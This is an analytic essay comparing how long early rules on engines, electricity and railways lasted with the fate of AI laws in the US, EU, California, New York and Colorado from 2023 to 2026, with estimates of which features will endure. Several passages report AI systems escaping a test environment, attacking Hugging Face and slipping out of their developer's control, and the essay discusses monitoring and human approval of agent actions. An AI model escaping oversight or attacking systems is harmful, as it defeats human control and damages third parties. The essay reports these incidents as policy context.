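The famous examples are a biased sample of old laws, because absurd rules make good stories and successful rules attract little attention once people are used to them. Some of the stories may not be true, such as the one about Pennsylvania drivers hiding pieces of their cars in the bushes.

Suppose legislators adopt 100 restrictions and later repeal 20. If people remember half of the repealed rules but only one in 20 of the survivors, they will remember ten repealed rules and four survivors. They would conclude that legislators repeal about 70 per cent of restrictions, when the true figure is 20 per cent.

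American jaywalking laws are a good example of a rule so successful that few people today would think of staying on the pavement as a restriction somebody had to campaign for. According to Norton, people now assume that streets were always for vehicles and that children playing in them were always in the wrong place. But in 1913 a Chicago judge said the streets belonged to the city, "not to the automobilists".

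Histories of repeal also leave out failed proposals, such as Cincinnati's ordinance, because there was nothing to repeal, and this hides much of the industry's influence. Legislators may also have avoided proposing rules they expected to fail, and those rules left even less evidence.

### The cases side by side

The table gives the main cases, starting with the rules that fell or failed. "Yes" means a condition was present, which does not prove that it caused the outcome. The number of users is a poor guide to whether a rule fell, since several rules fell before the machine was common and others lasted long after it was. Industry opposition and disasters are better guides, but their effects are hard to separate from how much a rule cost and whether a practical remedy existed.

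| Rule | Outcome | Many users | Industry opposed it | Machine had changed | Widely broken | Followed a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banning orders, 1861 | Repealed in 1865 | No | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Red flag, 1865 | Dropped in 1878 | Partly | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
| Old locomotive rules for cars | Carve-out in 1896 | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Electricity purchase after 21 years, 1882 | Extended to 42 years in 1888 | No | Yes | No | No | No |
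| Graubünden car ban, 1900 | Lifted in 1925 | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| British 20 mph limit, 1903 | Abolished in 1930 | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cincinnati speed governors, 1923 | Rejected by voters | Yes | Yes | No | Never in force | No |
| New York buried wires, 1884 | Enforced from 1889 | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Steamboat boiler tests, 1852 | Tightened in 1871 | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
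| British railway brakes, 1889 | Successor rules in force | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| American railway couplers, 1893 | Tightened in 1903 | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Mackinac car ban, 1898 | Still in force | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Park Avenue steam ban, 1903 | Steam never returned | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| British number plates, 1903 | Still required | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

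## What has happened to the first AI rules, 2023 to 2026

The first AI rules have changed faster than most of the older rules on engines and electricity did. The US government revoked its first reporting rule after less than 15 months, and Colorado replaced its main AI law before the original took effect. The European Union used a single regulation to postpone some duties and add new bans. California and New York ended up with weaker laws than their legislatures first passed.

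None of these rules is old enough to count as durable, but it is already possible to compare the provisions lawmakers gave up with those they kept. Postponement, which keeps a rule on the statute book but gives it a later starting date, has been especially common.

### The federal reporting rule of 2023

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 required companies to tell the government about their training plans for frontier models (the most capable general AI models of the time), how they protected the finished models from theft, and the results of safety tests. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a type of legal trigger called a compute threshold. It did not stop anyone from training or releasing a model.

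The Commerce Department proposed detailed regulations requiring quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finished them. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, without replacing its reporting duty. Presidents seldom revoke earlier executive orders, according to research that Freitas-Groff cites, but the Republican Party had promised in its election platform to revoke this one.

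The same administration later moved towards closer supervision. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. It also says a bill requiring government approval before a model's release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Companies therefore seem to face more demanding oversight than they did under Biden's order. But Congress has not written this oversight into law, so a later president could probably drop it as easily as Trump dropped the reporting rule.

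### What California kept from its vetoed bill

In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have made developers of frontier models take precautions against "critical harm", such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed Senate Bill 53, which had the same sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener. It took effect in January 2026.

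SB 1047 never became law, so SB 53 did not repeal or replace anything. The table compares their main provisions.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million in training cost | Over 10²⁶ calculations; most duties only for developers with revenue over $500 million | Kept, with a new size test |
| Written safety plan | Required, with an edited public copy | Required and published | Kept |
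| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Kept, usually with more time |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required | Dropped |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No | Dropped |
| Outside audits | Yearly | None, but developers must describe any use of outside evaluators | Dropped |
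| Identity checks on customers of large computing clusters | Required | Not required | Dropped |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | Reduced |

SB 53 kept the requirements to document and report, but dropped those that could have stopped a release or forced a change in the model. The maximum penalty for a first serious violation also fell, from $50 million to $1 million for a model that cost $500 million in computing to train.

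Newsom wrote in his veto of SB 1047 that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". Yet SB 53, which he later signed, has the same compute threshold. He may have changed his mind, or he may have objected less to the threshold because the duties attached to it were lighter.

SB 53 also has a preemption clause that bars cities and counties in California from adding new rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

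### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it would have prohibited the release of a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislators had agreed to amend it. The amendments brought most of the text into line with SB 53, removed the prohibition on risky releases, and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and added an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers. AI Law Tracker, a website that follows state laws, lists the Act as taking effect on 1 January 2027.

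New York therefore replaced the law's strictest rule before any company had to obey it. The two states now have similar laws, which makes it cheaper for a developer to comply with both. This also weakens a common argument for preemption, that companies cannot cope with a different law in every state.

### Colorado replaces a law that never started

Colorado's 2024 Act dealt instead with the risk of unlawful discrimination by software that helps employers, landlords, lenders and others decide whom to hire, house or lend to. From February 2026, it required developers and users of such software to take reasonable care to prevent this discrimination, according to the official summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

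Governor Jared Polis signed the Act in May 2024 but asked legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to the National Law Review. They could not agree on how, and in a special session in August 2025 they only postponed the start date to 30 June 2026.

In April 2026 Elon Musk's xAI challenged Colorado's 2024 Act in federal court, which temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April (Scace 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said he would not enforce the Act that summer while the state prepared a new law (Lowenstein Sandler). Polis signed a replacement on 14 May, so the 2024 Act will never take effect (Morrison Foerster 2026).

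The Colorado General Assembly's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers automated tools that "materially influence" decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. The table compares it with the 2024 Act.

| Provision | 2024 Act | 2026 Act | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Developers and users | None | Repeal |
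| Risk programme, impact assessment and yearly review | Users | None | Repeal |
| Telling the attorney general about discrimination | Within 90 days | None | Repeal |
| Information from developers to users | Included material for impact assessments | Intended uses, types of training data, known limits, instructions | Replacement |
| Notice to the person affected | Yes | Yes, with an explanation within 30 days of an unfavourable decision | Replacement |
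| Chance to correct wrong data | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Human review of an unfavourable decision | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable | Replacement |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem | Kept, with a grace period |
| Most health-care decisions | Fewer exemptions | Exempt from most of the law | Carve-out |

Suppose a landlord's screening software gives a tenant a low score and the landlord rejects the tenant. Under the 2024 Act, the landlord would have had to assess the software for discrimination before using it. Under the new law, the landlord must disclose that software is involved and later explain its role in the rejection. The tenant can then correct a wrong entry, such as another person's eviction, and ask for a person to review the decision. If the landlord ignores the request, the tenant cannot sue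 under this law and must rely on the attorney general to act. The tenant can still sue under the state's ordinary discrimination laws.

The new law also divides liability in such a discrimination case between developers and users according to their relative fault. It voids contract terms that would make one pay for the other's discrimination. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) advised businesses to review their contracts with AI suppliers immediately.

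Unusually, the law's 60-day grace period expires on 1 January 2030 while the duties on businesses continue. Enforcement will therefore become stricter if legislators do nothing. Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865 and Motor Car Act of 1903, by contrast, would have expired without action by Parliament. Enforcement may still be light, because the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 and the equivalent of 0.4 of a full-time employee to carry out the law in its first year.

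Businesses are still pressing for more time. The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect. He published an interim draft on 6 October 2026 and held a hearing on 26 October. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), submitted for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and any duty to follow them. The attorney general had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* describes similar requests from technology and banking groups.

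xAI's lawsuit was still continuing in October, according to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that the suit could also delay the new law.

No business ever had to follow Colorado's 2024 Act, so nobody can say whether it would have reduced discrimination or cost businesses too much. Critics of Britain's Electric Lighting Act of 1882 could point to six years in which hardly anyone used its powers, but Colorado's legislators had only predictions.

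### What the European Union postponed and what already applies

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were scheduled to start in stages over three years. The largest group of duties covers "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because of how they are used, such as software that selects job applicants. Others are parts of products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Providers of either kind must manage risks, keep records, and design the system so that people can oversee it.

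In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the AI Act's timetable. The resulting law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. That was six days before the first duties for high-risk AI systems would have started.

| Duty | Original start | Start now | Position in early December 2026 |
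|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged | Applies |
| Staff training in AI | February 2025 | Unchanged | Applies, in a softer form |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged | Applies; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Telling people about chatbots and deepfakes | August 2026 | Unchanged | Applies |
| Machine-readable marks on AI output | August 2026 | December 2026 for older systems | Applies |
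| Ban on AI for sexual images without consent and child abuse material | None | December 2026 | Applies |
| High-risk uses | August 2026 | December 2027 | Postponed by 16 months |
| High-risk products | August 2027 | August 2028 | Postponed by 12 months |

The official reason for the delay was that governments were not ready. Businesses were waiting for technical standards that would tell them how to comply, and many countries had not set up the authorities that would supervise them. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which office would act as their contact point, but only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai.

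The late standards are a reasonable excuse for the delay in Europe, and American railways did fit automatic couplers after similar delays. But the railways already knew in the 1890s which couplers to buy, while European businesses still need the standards. If the standards are late again, governments will have the same reason for another delay.

The postponement also exempts more systems. A high-risk system that is already on the market when the duties start is exempt until its maker changes the design significantly, and anyone can go on selling the same model. Under the old timetable, a recruitment tool launched in 2027 would have had to comply. It can now remain exempt as long as its design does not change significantly, but if it is intended for use by public authorities, it must comply by August 2030.

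Other changes were permanent. Companies used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but a weaker rule now requires them only to take measures to support this. Machinery moved out of the Act's main high-risk rules, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028.

The same regulation made other parts of the law stricter. It banned AI systems made to produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that lack reasonable safeguards against producing such images. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). The regulation also gave the Commission's AI Office wider powers over products that companies build on their own general-purpose models.

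The duties on general-purpose models, including frontier models, were neither repealed nor delayed. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect these models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

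In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had got out of a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, 高 reports. By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

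### Police cameras and driverless cars

Most of the laws above regulate how companies build or document AI. A few governments have instead banned particular uses of AI, much as Graubünden banned cars from its roads.

In 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban its police and other departments from using facial recognition, and Boston followed in 2020. In 2021 Virginia's legislature barred local police from using the technology unless a later statute expressly allowed it, and passed such a statute the next year. From July 2022 police could use facial recognition for listed purposes, such as identifying a suspect, if the software had scored at least 98 per cent accuracy across demographic groups in federal tests. They could not use it to track people in real time or rely on a match to get a warrant.

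New Orleans, like Virginia, replaced a ban on facial recognition with conditions. It banned the technology in December 2020, and in July 2022 the council voted 4 to 2 to let police use it in investigations of violent crime. In May 2025 The Washington Post reported that New Orleans police had been receiving live alerts from a private network of facial recognition cameras for two years without the council's authorisation. The police chief had paused the alerts in April.

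San Francisco and Boston kept their bans on police use of facial recognition while Virginia and New Orleans relaxed theirs. The number of users cannot explain the difference, because the police were the only users in each place. But police chiefs can speak directly to a council, and in New Orleans they did so when violent crime was rising. A ban on a tool that public officials want may be easier to reverse than a ban on a private product, because the people who want the tool back already work for the government.

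California took the opposite order with driverless cars, allowing them first and restricting them after incidents. On 11 November 2026 it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), several had driven into a closed construction area and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries, and it also paused freeway rides in the rest of the country.

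The freeway ban is narrow compared with the daytime banning orders of the 1860s. Waymo's cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Unlike traction engine owners, the company also had a large record of safe driving. In its own analysis of 270 million miles, its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That average is weak evidence of how the cars behave in a closed construction area on a freeway, so the restriction is compatible with the safety record.

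### Attempts to override state laws

Since 2025 some members of Congress have tried to preempt state AI laws, usually arguing that companies need one national rule. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI rules for ten years. Senators tied the moratorium to federal broadband money and then considered shortening it to five years. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

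Supporters tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill, and failed. In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order that set up a team of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, but it can make the law more expensive to defend. Colorado's 2024 Act was a frequent target. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) notes that the administration was still citing the Act in a July 2026 proposal against state laws, two months after Colorado had repealed it.

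Congress then considered offering federal safety rules in exchange for preemption. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). In July they and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments. Its sponsors still said they wanted to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

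By early December the leading proposals no longer preempted stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues compare three of them and call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Each of the three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Main sponsor | Distinctive provisions |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Lori Trahan | Least prescriptive; no binding federal safety standards |
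| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Don Beyer, with Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for a model's unintended actions; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

None of the three is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start even if Congress passed it. Congress has also been slow with milder bills. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). States have continued to legislate. Since October 2026, for example, Connecticut has required employers that give formal notice of layoffs to disclose whether AI was involved, Mills reports.

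### Lobbying and election money

AI companies and their investors have spent far more on politics than the opponents of Cincinnati's speed governors did. In August 2025 the political fund Leading the Future started with commitments of more than $100 million. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The fund favours a single national policy and opposes strict state laws. Meta committed tens of millions of dollars to separate funds for state elections.

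The other side also has money, some of it from the AI industry. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Leading the Future's initial commitments were at least five times as large, an imbalance similar to the one in Cincinnati, but Public First Action could also raise money from others.

A company can sincerely want some regulation and still prefer rules it can easily meet, so its donations are a poor guide to which provisions it will accept. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

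Advocacy groups have relied more on public alarm about recent incidents. In September 2026, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Future of Life Institute wrote to Senate leaders about that summer's "wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and whistleblowers' accounts. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition asked them to set binding government standards, require independent audits and preserve strong state laws. The same week, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

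The bills before Congress are a more direct test of what the spending achieved than election results, because candidates win and lose for many reasons. Leading the Future wanted a national policy that would displace state laws, but a month after the November elections none of the three main frontier AI bills would override stronger state laws. Industry pressure had more success in the states, where it helped remove the release bans from California's and New York's laws and the duty of care from Colorado's. The opponents won each time before the provision took effect, as they did with the British coupling clause of 1889.

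## Which features of AI rules are likely to last

An AI law usually combines several features, and some may last longer than others, as happened with the locomotive Acts. To last, a feature must come into force and then stay in force. Since 2023, lawmakers have removed many of the strictest provisions before they took effect.

The percentages in the table estimate only the chance that a rule already in force in a large jurisdiction, or a recognisable successor, will still be applied 20 years later. A reasonable starting point is 80 per cent, roughly the share of narrowly passed American referendum policies that Freitas-Groff found in force after a century. The estimates are higher for rules whose burden stays low as AI improves, and lower for rules that become more burdensome or depend on a number that will go out of date. They are rough judgements, and someone who weighed the same cases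 differently could easily move most of them by 15 points.

| Feature | Nearest historical match | Chance of lasting 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Compute or cost figure fixed by statute | Weight limit for light locomotives, 1896 | 15% |
| Threshold that a regulator can change | Vehicle weight classes, 1930 | 65% |
| Approval before release | Steamboat boiler tests, 1852 | 50% |
| Human approval of each action | Attendant walking ahead, 1865 | 10% |
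| Outside audits | Insurers' testing of electrical products, 1890s | 70% |
| Disclosure and incident reporting | Number plates, 1903 | 90% |
| Whistleblower protection | Injured railway workers' rights, 1893 | 90% |
| Ordinary liability for damage | Right to sue engine owners, 1865 | 95% |
| Special liability for AI | Presumption of negligence for steamboats, 1838 | 55% |
| Ban on a use with few defenders | Steam on Park Avenue, 1903 | 85% |
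| Ban on a tool that officials want | Graubünden's car ban, 1900 | 40% |
| Ban on more capable systems | Graubünden's car ban, 1900 | 15% |

### Thresholds that catch too little or too much

California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered a model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost over $100 million. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 note in the Washington University Law Review, cites a think tank's projection that the cost of this much training would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029.

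The cost would therefore fall to a fifth in five years, or by about 27 per cent a year at a steady rate. At that rate, it would drop from $155 million to $100 million in about 1.4 years. After that, a model just over the compute threshold would have fallen outside the law. By 2029 a developer could have used about three times the threshold amount of computing without spending $100 million.

The cost of training may actually have fallen faster. The law review note cites a report that Anthropic spent a few tens of millions of dollars to train Claude 3.7, released in early 2025, with just under 10²⁶ calculations. However, the press got the figure second-hand.

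SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the compute threshold starting in 2027, but not lower the cost threshold. The agency could therefore have exempted expensive models but not extended the law to models below the cost threshold. An earlier draft covered any model likely to perform as well as one above the compute threshold, but legislators removed that clause after technology companies objected.

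The 1865 definition of a locomotive, by contrast, was so broad that it covered even motor tricycles 30 years later. People covered by a broad definition complain, as motorists did until Parliament exempted them. Developers have no reason to complain about a threshold that doesn't cover their models, so it can stay in law for years while applying to fewer and fewer of the models that worried legislators.

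California's later law, SB 53, dropped the cost test and kept the compute threshold, so the law will cover more models as costs fall. That is closer to the 1865 mistake, although a separate revenue test exempts smaller companies from most duties.

The strongest objection to any compute threshold is that a dangerous model might not need much computing. The law review note gives the hypothetical example of a model smaller than GPT-3 trained only on material about weapons. Training GPT-3 took an estimated 3.14 × 10²³ calculations, about 0.3 per cent of California's threshold. The advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can work out before training starts whether the law will apply, which is much harder with a test of what the finished model can do.

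### The argument over perplexity

In late 2026 two leading AI companies began to discuss a different measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 2 means that predicting the next fragment of text is, on average, as uncertain for the model as a choice between two equally likely options. Developers usually quote the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction.

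Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to stop at an agreed limit until they reach a definite milestone in monitoring AI behaviour, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). OpenAI's loss on private computer code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and its models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

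On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the measure in a broader proposal. Under it, limits on how far AI may exceed human ability could loosen as safety methods improved, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

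Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he thought limiting models by loss had serious drawbacks. Developers measure loss after pretraining, the first stage of training, and before reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards good results. If a limit covered only pretraining, developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warned "may be a more dangerous path".

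In Kaplan's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of capabilities. A later model, o3, scored 149 with roughly the same loss as GPT-4o (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). The writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit on loss set a little beyond GPT-4's level in 2023 would therefore have missed most of OpenAI's progress in those years.

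Companies are also hard to compare, because each tests its models on its own code and has its own way of dividing text into fragments called tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes Anthropic's loss per token look lower. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.77. That gap is as large as OpenAI's whole improvement from 0.99 to 0.76.

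This problem looks fixable, since developers could measure loss per character on a shared text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could build a shared test fairly easily. They worry more about cheating. A very capable model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, and subtler tricks would be harder to spot, so auditors would need to inspect the training data and methods. Companies could also keep discovering better training methods without using them. If one company then broke the limit, or a thief stole the methods, AI capabilities could catch up very quickly. Larsen, Lifland and Westover still favour a limit, because it would slow development and others could improve the standard later.

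The Steamboat Act of 1852 used a better measure than perplexity, because its pressure test directly checked boilers for the weakness that killed people. Perplexity is more like tyre width, which an 1878 rule regulated because it was related to road damage. The American coupler law is a useful precedent for the procedure, because it let a federal regulator step in if the railways failed to agree on a standard. OpenAI's proposal has no such fallback. A limit based on perplexity alone probably has less than a one in ten chance of lasting 20 years, but companies could well keep publishing the figures.

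### Approval, audits and human control

Rules requiring approval before release could last if there is a good test and an agency to apply it. Several bills before Congress would create such an agency, but nobody has yet found a test for advanced AI equivalent to the boiler test. Without such a test, approval could mean as little as it did under the steamboat Act of 1838.

Approval also becomes more burdensome as development speeds up. A three-month review hardly matters for a product that will sell for ten years, but it could take up half the useful life of a model that a rival will overtake in six months. The main counterargument is that approval can create supporters. Companies with approved models might defend a rule that keeps out new competitors, and customers might refuse to buy models without approval. These considerations roughly balance, so the estimate is an even chance that approval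 requirements last.

Outside audits should last somewhat longer because auditors can change their tests without a new law, as the insurers' laboratory in Chicago did for electrical products. In September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

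Anthropic has also said that it will bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk staff. According to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the evaluators would verify its safety practices and report incidents.

Audits could last and still achieve little. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up part of the White House accord as "police yourselves". An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has much the same incentive to be lenient as the steamboat inspectors of 1838 did.

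A rule that a person must approve every action of an AI system is the closest modern match for the 1865 rule requiring an attendant on foot, because both hold machines back to a human pace. If an AI agent took an action every five seconds and a reviewer needed 30 seconds to check each one, the agent would need six reviewers working without a break. An agent twice as fast would need 12.

Heavy locomotives are the best counterexample, since Morrison's 1930 bill still required attendants for them. Human approval could similarly last for rare and dangerous actions, such as firing a weapon, where a 30-second delay does little harm compared with a mistake. Milder duties that don't tie a system to the speed of a human reviewer also have better prospects. For example, the EU requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them, and Colorado will let people ask for a human review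 of certain decisions.

### Reporting, whistleblowers and liability

Incident reporting resembles number plates in that it does not limit what the technology can do, and the information is useful whatever the main danger turns out to be. It also has support from people who disagree about much else. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reports that after OpenAI published policy ideas in April 2026, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI praised its suggestions on audits, incident reports and restrictions on certain uses, but also pointed to OpenAI executives' role in lobbying against regulation.

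What companies must report will probably change. Anthropic already publishes estimates of how much of its research is done by AI and how well its staff can oversee AI agents, which few people would have thought to require in 2023. A law that lets a regulator revise the reporting requirements is more likely to last than one that fixes them.

Biden's reporting rule lasted less than 15 months, which is evidence against expecting such rules to last. But it rested on an executive order, and the forecast is less optimistic for those than for statutes. Disclosure can also put a company at a disadvantage. Pachocki wrote that publishing OpenAI's loss figures gave competitors a clearer view of the company's position. And reporting does not ensure that anyone acts on the reports, as the Armagh railway's long delay over its brakes showed.

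The nearest match to whistleblower protection among the older laws is the American rule of 1893 on railway workers injured by illegal equipment, though it is not a close one. Both rules protect employees who know about a hazard, and neither depends on the design of the machine. Whistleblower protection could be weak in practice if an employer can find another reason to dismiss someone, but that would not give legislators a reason to repeal it.

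Ordinary liability is the feature most likely to last because it does not depend on an AI law. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had lost control of autonomous agents at least 80 times in testing. The Rupture Brief reports the state's allegation that hundreds of agents took part in July's attack on Hugging Face, which lasted more than two days. The court has not decided whether OpenAI is liable, but the state could sue without waiting for Congress.

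Special liability rules are less likely to last. Congress dropped its presumption of negligence for boiler explosions after 14 years. A new law that made developers pay for any unintended action of a model might be dropped too if insurers could not price the risk. Neither form of liability can deal with the worst cases, since a company cannot pay for damage that far exceeds its assets, and nobody would be left to compensate after a disaster that killed everyone.

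### Bans on uses and bans on more capable AI

A ban on a particular use can last if people have a good substitute or few people will defend the use. The EU's ban on AI made to produce sexual images of people without their consent meets both conditions, because legitimate businesses do not need such systems and a politician would gain little by asking for them back. By contrast, the police are influential defenders of their own use of facial recognition. Even a ban on a use that few people defend could fail if officials did not enforce it, and enforcement is harder for software than for locomotives because software is easier to hide.

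A ban on more capable AI would be much harder to keep in force. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban the development or deployment of superintelligent AI. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator was running and had set rules for reviewing models. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying advanced systems (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

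According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the new agency would have the power to monitor frontier systems throughout their development and to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek international agreements and use export controls to stop other countries from building such systems.

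The definition could be as broad as the one in 1865. It covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. Models already solve open mathematical problems, and the summary does not specify how many other tasks would count as a broad range. A court might rule that the ban covers products already in daily use, which would give their users good reason to demand an exemption. A second part of the definition, on systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, is narrower but would be harder to test safely.

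The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, Cappelletti reports, although its supporters include employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If it did pass, Graubünden's experience suggests that support would last longest if few people saw the benefits of what it banned. A ban on systems that do not yet exist takes away nothing people already have. But if another country built such systems safely, its hospitals or factories could show people those benefits, as the post bus did for cars.

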